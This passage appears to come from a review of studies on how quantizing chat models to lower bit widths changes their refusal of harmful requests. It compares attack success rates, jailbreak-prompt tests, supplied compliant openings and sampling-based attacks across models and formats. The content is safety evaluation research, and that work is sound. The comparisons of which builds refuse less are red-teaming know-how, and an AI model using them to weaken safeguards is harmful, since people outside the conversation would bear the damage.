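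Abbas and colleagues stopped replies even earlier, at 64 tokens. When they allowed 256 tokens for two of their models, at most three keyword labels changed per model and bit width, all of them to refusal. This suggests that the shorter limit missed few refusals, which usually come early in a reply. It is weaker evidence about harmful compliance, which may only become visible later and which a keyword check can't measure.

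### How many prompts are enough

A study with few prompts can miss a substantial loss. Banterhearts measured refusal with 100 to 220 prompts per build and calculated that the smallest change it would detect four times out of five was 18.3 points. The biggest losses in Kadadekar's data are far larger, but some of the builds classed as dangerous lost only 12 to 16 points. The cut-off for that class was 10 points. The analysis also made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two of the smaller apparent losses could be due to chance.

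The 18.3-point figure is about what the textbook formula gives for two separate groups of just under 120 prompts. Comparing the same prompts pair by pair can detect smaller shifts, because most labels don't change. If a share d of n labels changes, chance alone moves the refusal rate by about √(d/n), and the smallest reliably detectable shift is roughly 2.8 times that. If 20% of labels change, the smallest detectable shift is about 12 points for 100 prompts, 8 for 220 and 5 or 6 for 520.

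A study with low sensitivity to small changes can make a steady loss of refusal look like a threshold. If a model loses 6 points of refusal at each step from 16 bits to 8, 4 and 3, a study with an 80% chance of detecting an 18.3-point loss would have about a 15% chance of finding a significant loss at 8 bits, 45% at 4 bits and nearly 80% at 3 bits. It could easily report that refusal survives down to 4 bits and fails at 3, although refusal fell by the same amount at each step. A finding of "no significant change at 4 bits" supports a threshold only if the study could have detected the loss that a steady decline would produce by that point.

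### What a comparison needs before it can locate a threshold

To find the bit width at which refusal drops, a study has to test the same model at several bit widths, using the same quantization method and prompts. The original model should refuse often enough for a drop to be measurable. The judge needs a separate label for incoherent replies. Batch order and the reply length limit should stay the same throughout.

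The study also needs a baseline for how much its labels shift when nothing important has changed. Kaya used the 8-bit build for this and reported each 4-bit shift beside the 8-bit one. An 8-bit build can behave differently from the original, as SmolLM2-1.7B shows, so a repeat run of the original is a useful second check.

Measuring a detector's sensitivity at two bit widths closely enough to rule out a 5-point change would take about 500 hand-labelled refusals at each width, if its sensitivity is near 80%. Concentrating on the prompts whose label changed requires less labelling. Abbas and colleagues recommend this approach, and Kaya used it, reading both replies to a prompt wherever the judge had labelled them differently, plus a random sample of the pairs it had labelled alike, in case it had missed a change. One person read all 400 pairs, which covered three models.

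Finally, the uncertainty has to be smaller than the differences between neighbouring bit widths. To claim a threshold between 4 and 3 bits, a study should compare the 3-bit and 4-bit builds directly and show that refusal falls more between them than in the previous step down to 4 bits. Finding a significant loss at 3 bits but not at 4 isn't enough. Kaya's design nearly meets this requirement, but it includes no build below 4 bits.

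## Whether 8-bit and 4-bit models still refuse

At 8 bits, nearly all the chat models that researchers have tested refuse about as often as their unquantized originals. At 4 bits, most models still refuse most plainly harmful requests, but some small ones refuse much less often than their originals, and at least one refuses more often.

### 8 bits

Kadadekar compared Q8_0 files of four models (1.2 to 3.2 billion weights) with the 16-bit originals. According to the language-model judge, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.6 percentage points. The experiments also included two models with about 7 billion weights, but according to Banterhearts, their baselines were Q8_0 files, so their results can't be used to measure refusals lost between 16 and 8 bits.

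None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant change in compliance after correction for the number of tests. The most informative result is for Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, because the original model's compliance rate left plenty of room for a rise or a fall. The 8-bit build complied with 1.3 percentage points fewer prompts than the original (95% interval −3.8 to +1.0), so a rise of much more than a point is unlikely. The Q8_0 file of the same model, which Kaya made with llama.cpp, was 2.8 points less compliant than its own original. That difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.027), but it was one of four such comparisons and was not significant after correction.

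In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, only one of eight models changed significantly at 8 bits. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 10.2 points more often by the corrected keyword detector and 12.3 points more often by WildGuard. The average refusal rate over all eight models rose from 58.0% to 59.4%, but the other seven changed by only about a tenth of a point on average. LLM.int8() rounds activations as well as weights, so rounding the weights may not be what changed SmolLM2-1.7B.

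In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested models on SORRY-Bench, a set of dangerous, illegal or otherwise inappropriate requests. Their 8-bit build of Qwen3-4B fulfilled 13.3% of 300 requests, against 14.7% for the original. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 56.7% to 59.8% of 450 requests. If about 10% of labels change at 8 bits, as they did for two of Kaya's models, samples of this size can't reliably detect a shift smaller than 4 or 5 percentage points.

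An older study, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), had similar results. It tested whether random changes to a prompt, such as deleted characters, get past a model's refusals. Safety held up when both weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits. With 4-bit weights, it tended to fall, by 10.5% for Llama 3.

These results are consistent with the steady-loss view if the loss at 8 bits is only about a point, because none of these studies could reliably detect a loss that small. Such a loss would matter little to anyone choosing a build. The main evidence for a larger loss at 8 bits comes from Chen and colleagues, whose comparison has problems discussed below.

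### Plain requests at 4 bits

Abbas and colleagues also made 4-bit NF4 builds of the same eight models and tested them on AdvBench's 520 plain harmful instructions. Refusal fell significantly in four models: by 4.0 points in SmolLM2-135M, 6.2 in Gemma-3-1B, 9.8 in SmolLM2-360M and 18.5 in SmolLM2-1.7B. The other four changed by 1.2 points or less, none significantly. WildGuard also flagged significantly more harmful replies from the same four models, so the keyword list didn't create the losses. The average rise in harmful compliance was modest, though, at 2.6 points after calibration to human labels.

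The share of changed labels helps to distinguish a real loss of refusals from random changes in both directions. In SmolLM2-1.7B, 28.1% of labels changed, or about 121 refusals lost and 25 gained, which is far too lopsided for chance. Gemma-3-1B lost about 62 refusals and gained about 30, so it also refused less overall, but nearly a third of its changes were toward refusal.

SmolLM2-1.7B is the model whose refusal rate rose from 16 bits to 8, by about 10 points. The rate then fell by almost 29 points from 8 bits to 4. Neither a steady loss of refusal as bit width decreases nor a sudden loss below some threshold would produce that pattern. However, the 8-bit and 4-bit methods differ in more than bit width, and those other differences may explain the reversal better than the number of bits does.

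Other small models refused nearly as often after quantization. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench prompts at full precision, and its refusal rate fell by 0.8 points at 4 bits, or about four prompts. A model with under 2 billion weights can evidently keep refusing after 4-bit rounding, at least when the requests are as direct as these.

Kaya's three models, with 3 to 4 billion weights, also mostly avoided harmful replies to direct requests at 4 bits. Kaya gave them 562 harmful requests, and the judge found harmful content in 4.3% of replies from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, up from 1.6% for the original, which is a significant rise but small in absolute terms. The rate fell from 6.4% to 4.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and rose from 0.4% to 0.5% for Qwen3-4B. Kaya made these 4-bit builds by plain round-to-nearest with groups of 64, without any special care in choosing the rounded values.

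The popular Q4_K_M format largely preserved refusals in two studies. Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M builds all stayed within 2.8 points of their baselines by the judge's labels, although the baseline for the two largest models was the 8-bit file. On Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate by keyword detection was 93.6% for the original and 90.5% for the Q4_K_M build. Kaya's two Q4_K_M builds did not shift significantly either. Kadadekar still declines to call the format safe in general, partly because one of the six builds failed the study's deployment rule. AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same models lost far more refusals at the same nominal bit width.

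### When a drop in refusal is mostly a broken build

Agnihotri and colleagues report one of the largest drops in refusal at 4 bits. Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 56.7% of SORRY-Bench requests at full precision and 77.6% in a plain 4-bit build.

Much of that rise probably comes from incoherent replies rather than harmful help. Agnihotri and colleagues separately measured repetition, and counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. By this measure, 3% of the original model's replies were incoherent, compared with 42% of the 4-bit version's. In one example, a user asked for a harsh insult and got a confused, circular sentence. A judge that checks only for compliance may count such a reply as compliant, although it doesn't help the user.

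The build also lost much of its general ability, with its score on a programming test falling from 41% to 9%. An AWQ build of the same model scored 38% on that test, gave incoherent replies 7.6% of the time and fulfilled only 3.6 percentage points more of the requests than the original. So 4 bits was enough for this model with a better rounding method, and the plain build is better evidence about models that have lost much of their general ability than about refusal.

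The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent. On a test of explicit, harmless instructions, its plain 4-bit build followed 82.3%, against 83.3% for the original. It fulfilled 19.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 14.7%. A rise of 4.3 points on 300 prompts could be chance, but Kaya's 4-bit build of a similar Qwen3-4B release rose by 3.8 points on the same benchmark, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.0. The two results together make a small loss fairly likely. (Both models saw five examples before each request in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, which ordinary users rarely provide, so their absolute rates may not carry over to normal chat.)

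Results on medical requests are similar for a somewhat larger model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on requests that breach medical ethics. The largest drop at 4 bits was in Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. This is a drop of 6.6 percentage points, which the study reports as 17.8% relative to the original rate. At full precision, the five models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of model affected refusal much more than quantizing to 4 bits did.

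### Jailbreak prompts and supplied openings

Direct requests are the easiest test for a safety-trained model, and a quantized build could pass it while refusing less firmly. Kaya therefore tested the three models in two harder settings, and set the main tests before collecting the data for them.

In one test, as in the churn measurements, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply. This measures how easily a model can be made to stop refusing. Kaya doesn't consider it a realistic attack on a downloaded model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly. Every build of a model received the same openings, so differences between builds can't come from the words supplied.

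When the models were given the opening of a reply, the judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit build's, an increase of 6.2 points (interval 2.8 to 9.8). The judge labeled the two builds' replies differently on 101 prompts. Only the 4-bit reply was labeled harmful on 68 of these, and only the full-precision reply on the other 33.

The human labels confirm the direction of the shift, which was 19.4 points by those labels and 11.0 points by Llama Guard's. Among the prompts that the judge had labelled differently for the two builds, human labellers marked only the 4-bit reply as harmful in 34 cases and only the original's reply in 9.

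The other two models did not shift. By the judge's labels, their 4-bit builds matched the originals to within 5 points, the margin Kaya had set in advance for equivalence. Estimates of the shift based on human labels were also near zero but too uncertain to establish equivalence.

In the more realistic setting, the models received disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and began their own replies. Kaya explored 200 prompts, then tested the findings on 400 new ones. On the new prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% and its 4-bit build 34.8%. The original fulfilled 54 prompts that the 4-bit build did not, and the reverse happened on 13. The drop was the same size when Kaya tripled the limit on reply length. On SORRY-Bench, the drop was 5.0 points.

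This is clear evidence that 4-bit rounding can push a model towards refusal, but the build also refused more harmless requests, so the change isn't clearly an improvement. The shift seems to depend on how the model opens its reply. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening for the same jailbreak prompts, the shift shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant.

The Qwen3-4B results show why the second set of prompts was needed. On the first 200 prompts, the 4-bit build fulfilled 10.0 percentage points more requests than the original (uncorrected p = 0.00018). On the 400 new prompts, the rise was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction. Kaya reports no significant shift for this model in either main setting. But the 3.8-point estimate is close to the small rises on SORRY-Bench, so "no large shift" may be a better summary than "no shift". Researchers who test many builds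 on a few prompts and report the most striking results will tend to overstate the effect of quantization in the same way.

The effect of 4-bit quantization on refusal appears to depend on the test setting, so testing only one of these settings would have been misleading. With supplied openings, quantization appears to weaken refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and have no effect on Llama-3.2-3B. With jailbreak prompts, it appears to have no significant effect on Qwen2.5-3B and to strengthen refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. The settings also use different requests, which may explain part of the difference.

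### Nine models at six temperatures

Prasad and Pal ran the largest test of ordinary 4-bit builds. They tested their nine models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, collecting about 2,000 replies for each combination.

Two models got worse at 4 bits. The decline was clearer in SmolLM3-3B, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature changed average attack success only modestly, but Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1.0.

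SmolLM3-3B belongs to the same family as the three SmolLM2 models that lost refusals in Abbas and colleagues' tests. Two groups using different 4-bit methods each found their largest loss in a SmolLM model (17.5 and 18.5 points). Perhaps something about how Hugging Face trains this family makes its refusals more likely to fail after quantization, although neither group tested this.

Prasad and Pal made the 8-bit builds with GPTQ and the 4-bit builds with AWQ, so the quantization method changes along with the bit width. If a model refuses less at 4 bits than at 8, either change could be responsible, which makes it harder to locate a threshold. Comparing each build with the original model doesn't have this problem.

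Given Kadadekar's large losses with AWQ, their result is also no promise about any particular AWQ file.

### The 42% figure for Llama 2

Chen and colleagues report the most alarming result at these bit widths. Quantizing Llama-2-7B-Chat with AWQ raised its attack success rate from 0.3% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. A separate check with a trained classifier gave almost the same figures, so mislabeled responses don't explain the increase.

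Chen and colleagues didn't test the original model and the AWQ builds in the same way. The original's 0.3% comes from its default sampling, while the figures for the builds come from a test that changes the sampling settings to get past refusal. This test also works on the unquantized original, which has an attack success rate of 29.8% at temperature 0.95.

Chen and colleagues do give a matched comparison elsewhere in the paper, which varies the temperature, *top-k* and *top-p*. Top-k restricts the choice of each token to the k most likely ones, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

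| Sampling setting | Original | 8-bit AWQ | 4-bit AWQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

The headline figure of 42.4% is in the last row, where the original model's figure is 25.1%. The increase within that setting is therefore 17.3 points rather than 42.1. Across the six settings, the 4-bit model's figure is 4.5 to 17.3 points higher than the original's, with an average difference of 11.8 points.

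That would still be a substantial loss, but the 8-bit results make it hard to attribute to rounding. Attack success averages 10.0 points higher in the 8-bit build than in the original, so about 85% of the rise at 4 bits is already present at 8 bits, where the rounding steps are 17 times smaller. In Gemma-7B-Instruct, the other model that Chen and colleagues tested, attack success rose by an average of 6.0 points at 8 bits and 6.2 at 4.

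If rounding were the cause, the effect should depend more on the amount of rounding. It seems more likely that the original's runs differed from those of both AWQ builds in some other way, such as the software or the prompt format, but this is a guess. Refusal might instead drop at a very small rounding error and then level off, though the 8-bit results from Kadadekar, Kaya and Abbas and colleagues count against this.

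Comparing the two AWQ builds with each other gives more reliable evidence, because whatever separated them from the original probably affected both. Going from 8 bits to 4 added between 0.9 and 3.3 points for Llama and no more than 0.5 for Gemma. In a different series of AWQ tests in the same paper, Llama's figure rose from 10.5% at 8 bits to 17.4% at 4. The increase from 8 bits to 4 in this study therefore ranges from almost nothing to about 7 points, depending on the model and the test.

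### Separating rounding from fine-tuning

The three other methods that Chen and colleagues tested also train the model further, so one has to know what the same training does to an unquantized model.

For harmful training data, the paper includes a full-precision control. Training the full-precision Llama model on ten harmful examples raised its attack success from 0.3% to 50.0%. The 4-bit builds that used the same data reached 71.2% to 85.3%, so more than half of the rise occurred without quantization. With 100 harmful examples, the control reached 80.3%. The 4-bit AQLM build was only 1.6 points higher, but the LLM-QAT and QLoRA builds were about 14 and 15 points higher. Those larger gaps may not come from rounding, because each method trains the weights differently.

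Harmless training data is the more relevant case, since few people quantize a model with harmful examples. For 4-bit builds trained on ordinary conversations, Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of 18.5% for AQLM, 16.9% for LLM-QAT and about 42% for QLoRA. They report no full-precision control trained on the same conversations. The rates for the 8-bit builds were less than 2 points lower in each case. Such a small difference would be expected if the training caused most of the loss of refusals, since the amount of training doesn't depend on the bit width.

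### The results together

The table gives shifts from the original in percentage points. A positive number means fewer refusals or more harmful replies. An asterisk marks a shift that Abbas and colleagues or Kaya found significant after correction, "n.s." means not significant, and a dash means no comparable figure.

| Study | Model | Method (8-bit; 4-bit) | 8-bit shift | 4-bit shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
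| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-135M | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | +4.0* |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-360M | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | +9.8* |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | LLM.int8(); NF4 | −10.2* | +18.5* |
| Abbas and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | +6.2* |
| Abbas and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | −1.0 |
| Abbas and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | +0.8 |
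| Abbas and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | +0.4 |
| Abbas and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B | LLM.int8(); NF4 | n.s. | −1.2 |
| Kaya, opening supplied | Qwen2.5-3B | round-to-nearest | +0.7 | +6.2* |
| Kaya, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B | round-to-nearest | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Kaya, opening supplied | Qwen3-4B | round-to-nearest | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | round-to-nearest | – | −2.3 |
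| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | round-to-nearest | −1.3 | −10.3* |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | Qwen3-4B | round-to-nearest | – | +3.8 |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | GPTQ; AWQ | – | +17.5 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | plain INT8; plain INT4 | +3.1 | +20.9 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | plain INT8; plain INT4 | −1.3 | +4.3 |
| Kadadekar | four models at 8 bits, six at 4 | Q8_0; Q4_K_M | within ±2.6 | within ±2.8 |
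| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Qwen2.5-7B | INT4 | – | +6.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, matched sampling | Llama-2-7B-Chat | AWQ | +3.4 to +15.9 | +4.5 to +17.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, matched sampling | Gemma-7B-Instruct | AWQ | +5.6 to +7.3 | +5.7 to +7.5 |

The sizes of the shifts aren't comparable across rows, because the studies used different prompts and judges, but their directions are informative. More of the 4-bit shifts are towards less refusal than towards more, and so are most of the large ones. This is consistent with a small average loss of refusal at 4 bits, with a wide spread around it. The table omits Prasad and Pal's eight other models. Attack success stayed the same or fell for seven of them, so including them would make the balance more even.

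Weak safety training only partly explains the losses. Gemma-3-1B refused 90.8% of the AdvBench prompts at full precision and still lost 6.2 points after quantization. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled nearly half of the jailbreak prompts at full precision, but quantization moved it towards refusal. A model that starts close to complying on many prompts can shift a long way towards either refusal or compliance.

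### Large models and the formats servers use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 8 billion weights. Companies that serve chatbots to many users run much larger models, often in floating-point formats that recent graphics chips can compute with directly.

A 4-bit floating-point number can hold 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. As in NF4, the values are closer together near zero. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight, plus a negligible amount for one more scale per matrix. MXFP4 uses larger blocks and takes 4.25 bits per weight.

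Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a refusal test on a far larger model. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses about 23 billion for each token, because it routes each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Reflection AI published the original and two quantized builds, one in 8-bit floating point (FP8) and one in NVFP4, both made without further training.

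| Beam version | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests fulfilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | 88.5% | 82.1% |

No figure changes by even one point. This is more impressive because both builds round more than the weights. The FP8 build also rounds most activations and the KV cache to 8 bits, and the NVFP4 build rounds the activations of the expert layers to 4 bits. Reflection AI tuned the NVFP4 rounding on long agent sessions, mostly software engineering, and the model kept its refusals even though those sessions weren't chosen to preserve them.

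This result is limited evidence because Reflection AI tested its own model, and a combined rate over all harm areas could hide a loss in one area and a gain in another. The NVFP4 build also leaves the attention layers and some others at 16 bits. These layers hold only about 2% of the weights, judging by the file size, which implies an average of about 4.7 bits per weight. But if refusal depends heavily on the attention layers, keeping them at 16 bits protected it, and a home user's 4-bit build that rounds every layer might behave differently.

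Not all small models are this stable in MXFP4. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled jailbreak prompts 16.0 percentage points less often than the original, a larger drop than the ordinary 4-bit build's. When the opening of the reply was supplied, MXFP4 builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed within a point of their originals. But in about one in ten replies to harmless prompts, the Qwen2.5-3B build failed to stop and wrote the user's next message. So a floating-point format doesn't by itself explain Beam's stability.

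The evidence that model size explains the difference is mixed. Qwen3-4B lost much less than Qwen3-1.7B under the same plain 4-bit rounding, and Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of a 3-billion-weight Llama lost less than those of a 1-billion-weight one. Larger models may lose less because more weights contribute to each decision and their errors partly cancel. But within the SmolLM2 family the loss grew with size, from 4.0 points at 135 million weights to 18.5 at 1.7 billion, possibly because the smallest models refused too little before quantization to lose much.

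Size doesn't protect a model against every kind of compression. Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache in models of up to 72 billion weights and found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

For ordinary weight quantization, the small-model results probably overstate the average loss that a large, well-trained model would suffer at 4 bits, but they are a poor guide to the worst case. Beam is one model with one carefully chosen 4-bit recipe, and losses in small models vary so much between models and builds that a single large model can't show how often a bad result occurs. A better test would quantize several sizes of one family, from about 1 to 70 billion weights, with the same tool and settings, and use prompts hard enough that the largest model doesn't refuse nearly all of them.

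## Where the sharp drop begins: 3-bit and 2-bit models

Large losses of refusal become common under 4 bits, but studies differ on where they start and how large they are. The method of counting refusals also matters more below 4 bits than at 8 or 4 bits. For example, the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B refuses 37% of harmful requests according to keyword detection and 98% according to a language-model judge.

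### Six models down the GGUF levels

Those two figures come from Kadadekar, who tested six chat models at GGUF levels from Q8_0 to Q2_K, plus the 16-bit originals of the four smallest. Each build answered 220 harmful prompts at temperature zero, 100 of them plain AdvBench instructions and 120 of them jailbreaks, with a limit of 256 tokens per reply. Banterhearts gives the refusal rates, in per cent, by keyword detector and by judge:

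| Model (billions of weights) | Measure | 16-bit | Q8_0 | Q6_K | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_S | Q2_K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B (1.2) | keyword | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 36.8 |
| | judge | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5) | keyword | 84.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 34.1 |
| | judge | 91.8 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 82.9 |
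| Phi-2 (2.8) | keyword | 58.6 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| | judge | 70.0 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (3.2) | keyword | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| | judge | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B (7.2) | keyword | – | 23.6 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 12.3 |
| | judge | – | 91.3 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
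| Qwen2.5-7B (7.6) | keyword | – | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 |
| | judge | – | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 96.1 |

Measured by keyword matching, the refusal rates of the two smallest models fall sharply between Q3_K_S and Q2_K, by 43 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 50 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This looks like a true threshold for the Qwen model, since its rate at Q3_K_S is still the same as the original model's. The Llama model had already lost 10.5 points between Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S, so its decline starts earlier and then gets much steeper.

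None of the larger models collapses this way. Qwen2.5-7B loses 10 points at Q3_K_S and less than 4 more at Q2_K. Phi-2 stays within 5 points of its original at every level. Llama-3.2-3B refuses more often at the two lowest levels than at full precision, which needs a separate explanation. Mistral-7B's keyword-based refusal rates mean little at any level, because it tends to decline with phrases such as "I'd rather not discuss", which aren't on the detector's keyword list.

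Judged refusal does not collapse in any model, and the losses come mostly at the last step. From Q3_K_S to Q2_K, it falls by 10.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7.1 in Mistral-7B and 3.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each drop is larger than the same model's change from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_S. The judge's scores therefore also show the decline starting at Q2_K, but the decline is several times smaller. Chance is unlikely to explain the 10.7-point drop, which amounts to about 23 replies, but it could explain the 3.9-point drop.

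Phi-2's steady keyword-based refusal rate may also hide a change. Banterhearts' analysis of refusal wording shows a 19-point drop in Phi-2's refusal rate at Q2_K, apparently on the 100 AdvBench prompts alone. If so, the Q2_K model refused fewer plain requests but more jailbreaks, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall rate.

### Lost refusals, new wording or broken text

If the judge's labels are correct and the keyword detector raises no false alarms, the detector caught 92% of the refusals by the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 41% of those by the Q2_K build. By the formula for detector errors, about 8 points of the 50-point drop in Qwen's measured refusal rate would then be a real loss of refusals, and the other 42 would be refusals that the detector no longer recognised. For Llama-3.2-1B, only about 2 points of the 57-point drop from full precision would be real, and the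 rest would come from the detector.

There is good evidence that the wording of refusals changed. At full precision, most of Llama-3.2-1B's refusals open with the same few words. At Q2_K that opening is still the most common, but its share of refusals is 51 percentage points lower, and many more refusals have a unique opening. The share of refusals with Qwen2.5-1.5B's usual opening fell by 54 percentage points.

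The refusals also got longer, by an average of 74 tokens for the Llama model and 162 for the Qwen model. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, so the quantized Qwen model's average refusal must use at least 60% of the limit. A polite refusal doesn't need that many tokens, so some of these replies may ramble or repeat themselves, and others may decline and then supply the content anyway.

Broken text is also a plausible explanation. The keyword detector and the judge gave the same label to 79% of AdvBench replies at Q8_0 but only 63% at Q2_K, and Banterhearts attributes the low figure to garbled output that neither handles well. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost a great deal of ability at Q2_K, falling 35 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and 48 points on ARC, a set of science questions. Guessing gets about 25% on four-choice questions, so a 35-point loss would reduce any model that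 started at 60% or below to the level of guessing.

Garbled text probably lowers the refusal rate measured by keywords and raises the one measured by the judge. Nonsense seldom contains a refusal phrase, so the keyword detector doesn't count it as a refusal. Kadadekar's judge labels replies as refusing or complying, with no label for nonsense, and may well label it a refusal because it doesn't help with the harmful request. The true refusal rate of the Qwen build could therefore lie anywhere between 34% and 83%.

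The judge found harmful compliance by the Qwen model on 8% of prompts at full precision and 17% at Q2_K. The rise is substantial, but 17% is far below the 66% that the keyword rate would imply if every missing refusal counted as harmful help.

Reading the replies would settle most of this. The two measures must give different results for at least 134 of the Llama build's 220 replies and 107 of the Qwen build's. A reader could sort these into refusals in unfamiliar words, refusals followed by harmful content, harmless replies that miss the point, and nonsense. If most are refusals in unfamiliar words, the build still refuses and the sharp drop is a counting error. If most are nonsense, the build has stopped working as a chat model, and we can learn little about its safety training from its refusal rate. Only replies with usable harmful content would show that the build stopped refusing but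 could still help.

### A change of judge

Kadadekar also changed judges between rounds of testing. An 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B judged the first round, which covered both Llama models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen2.5-7B was grading its own replies. Gemma 3 12B judged the second round, which added Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and later relabelled the replies from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. According to Banterhearts' description of its labels, the judged rates for the Llama GGUF builds still come from the Qwen judge.

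One judge labelled every level of a given model, so those levels can be compared with each other, but comparisons between models are less reliable. The Qwen judge also seems to label too many responses as refusals. It labelled Llama-3.2-3B's responses to all 220 prompts, including 120 jailbreaks, as refusals at every level, whereas Kaya's judge found that the same model fulfilled 45% of a different set of jailbreak prompts at full precision. A judge that nearly always answers "refusal" would miss a moderate loss. Llama-3.2-1B's 97.7% refusal rate at Q2_K is therefore weaker evidence that refusal survived than Qwen2.5-1.5B's 82.9%, which is based on Gemma's labels.

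The change of judge also complicates comparisons with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Gemma labelled those builds, but the baseline for the Llama models came from the Qwen judge. Stricter labelling may therefore explain part of the Llama models' judged losses. It can't explain all of them, because the keyword detector stayed the same and also found large drops.

Kadadekar's paper gives 16.4 points as the largest judged change at Q2_K, but the largest in the table above is 9.1 points, a rise in Phi-2. Later relabelling or a different treatment of partial refusals could explain the mismatch. Until someone resolves it, the judged losses at Q2_K are uncertain by several points.

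### Attack success at four bit widths

Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat down to 2 bits with four methods. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent and the rise at each step in percentage points.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Rise, 8 to 4 | Rise, 4 to 3 | Rise, 3 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWQ | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
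| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 25.0 | 14.7 |

Chen and colleagues write that attack success rises most steeply between 4 and 3 bits and then starts to level off. This is true of AWQ and QLoRA, but with AQLM and LLM-QAT, attack success rises more from 3 bits to 2 than from 4 to 3.

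With all four methods, though, removing one bit, from 4 to 3, raised attack success more than removing four, from 8 to 4. A threshold below 4 bits should produce this pattern, and the agreement between methods is more convincing than any single row. The results also fit the steady-loss view in one respect, because attack success rose at every step for every method.

Comparing bit widths within a row doesn't require a matched result for the unquantized model. It also mostly removes the effect of any further training, provided that each method's training was the same at every width. Rounding alone can't explain QLoRA's 82% at 2 bits, because the 8-bit build was already at 41.7%. The 40-point rise between them is more likely to reflect rounding.

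Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. If they used about 500 AdvBench prompts, chance could explain why AWQ's rise from 4 bits to 3 is 5 points larger than its rise from 8 to 4, but not QLoRA's gap of 24 points.

Going from 3 bits to 2 increases the rounding step by about two and a half times as much as going from 4 to 3, but attack success with AWQ rose by less. The loss of refusal may level off, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or the model may be too damaged to write a harmful answer that counts as a success.

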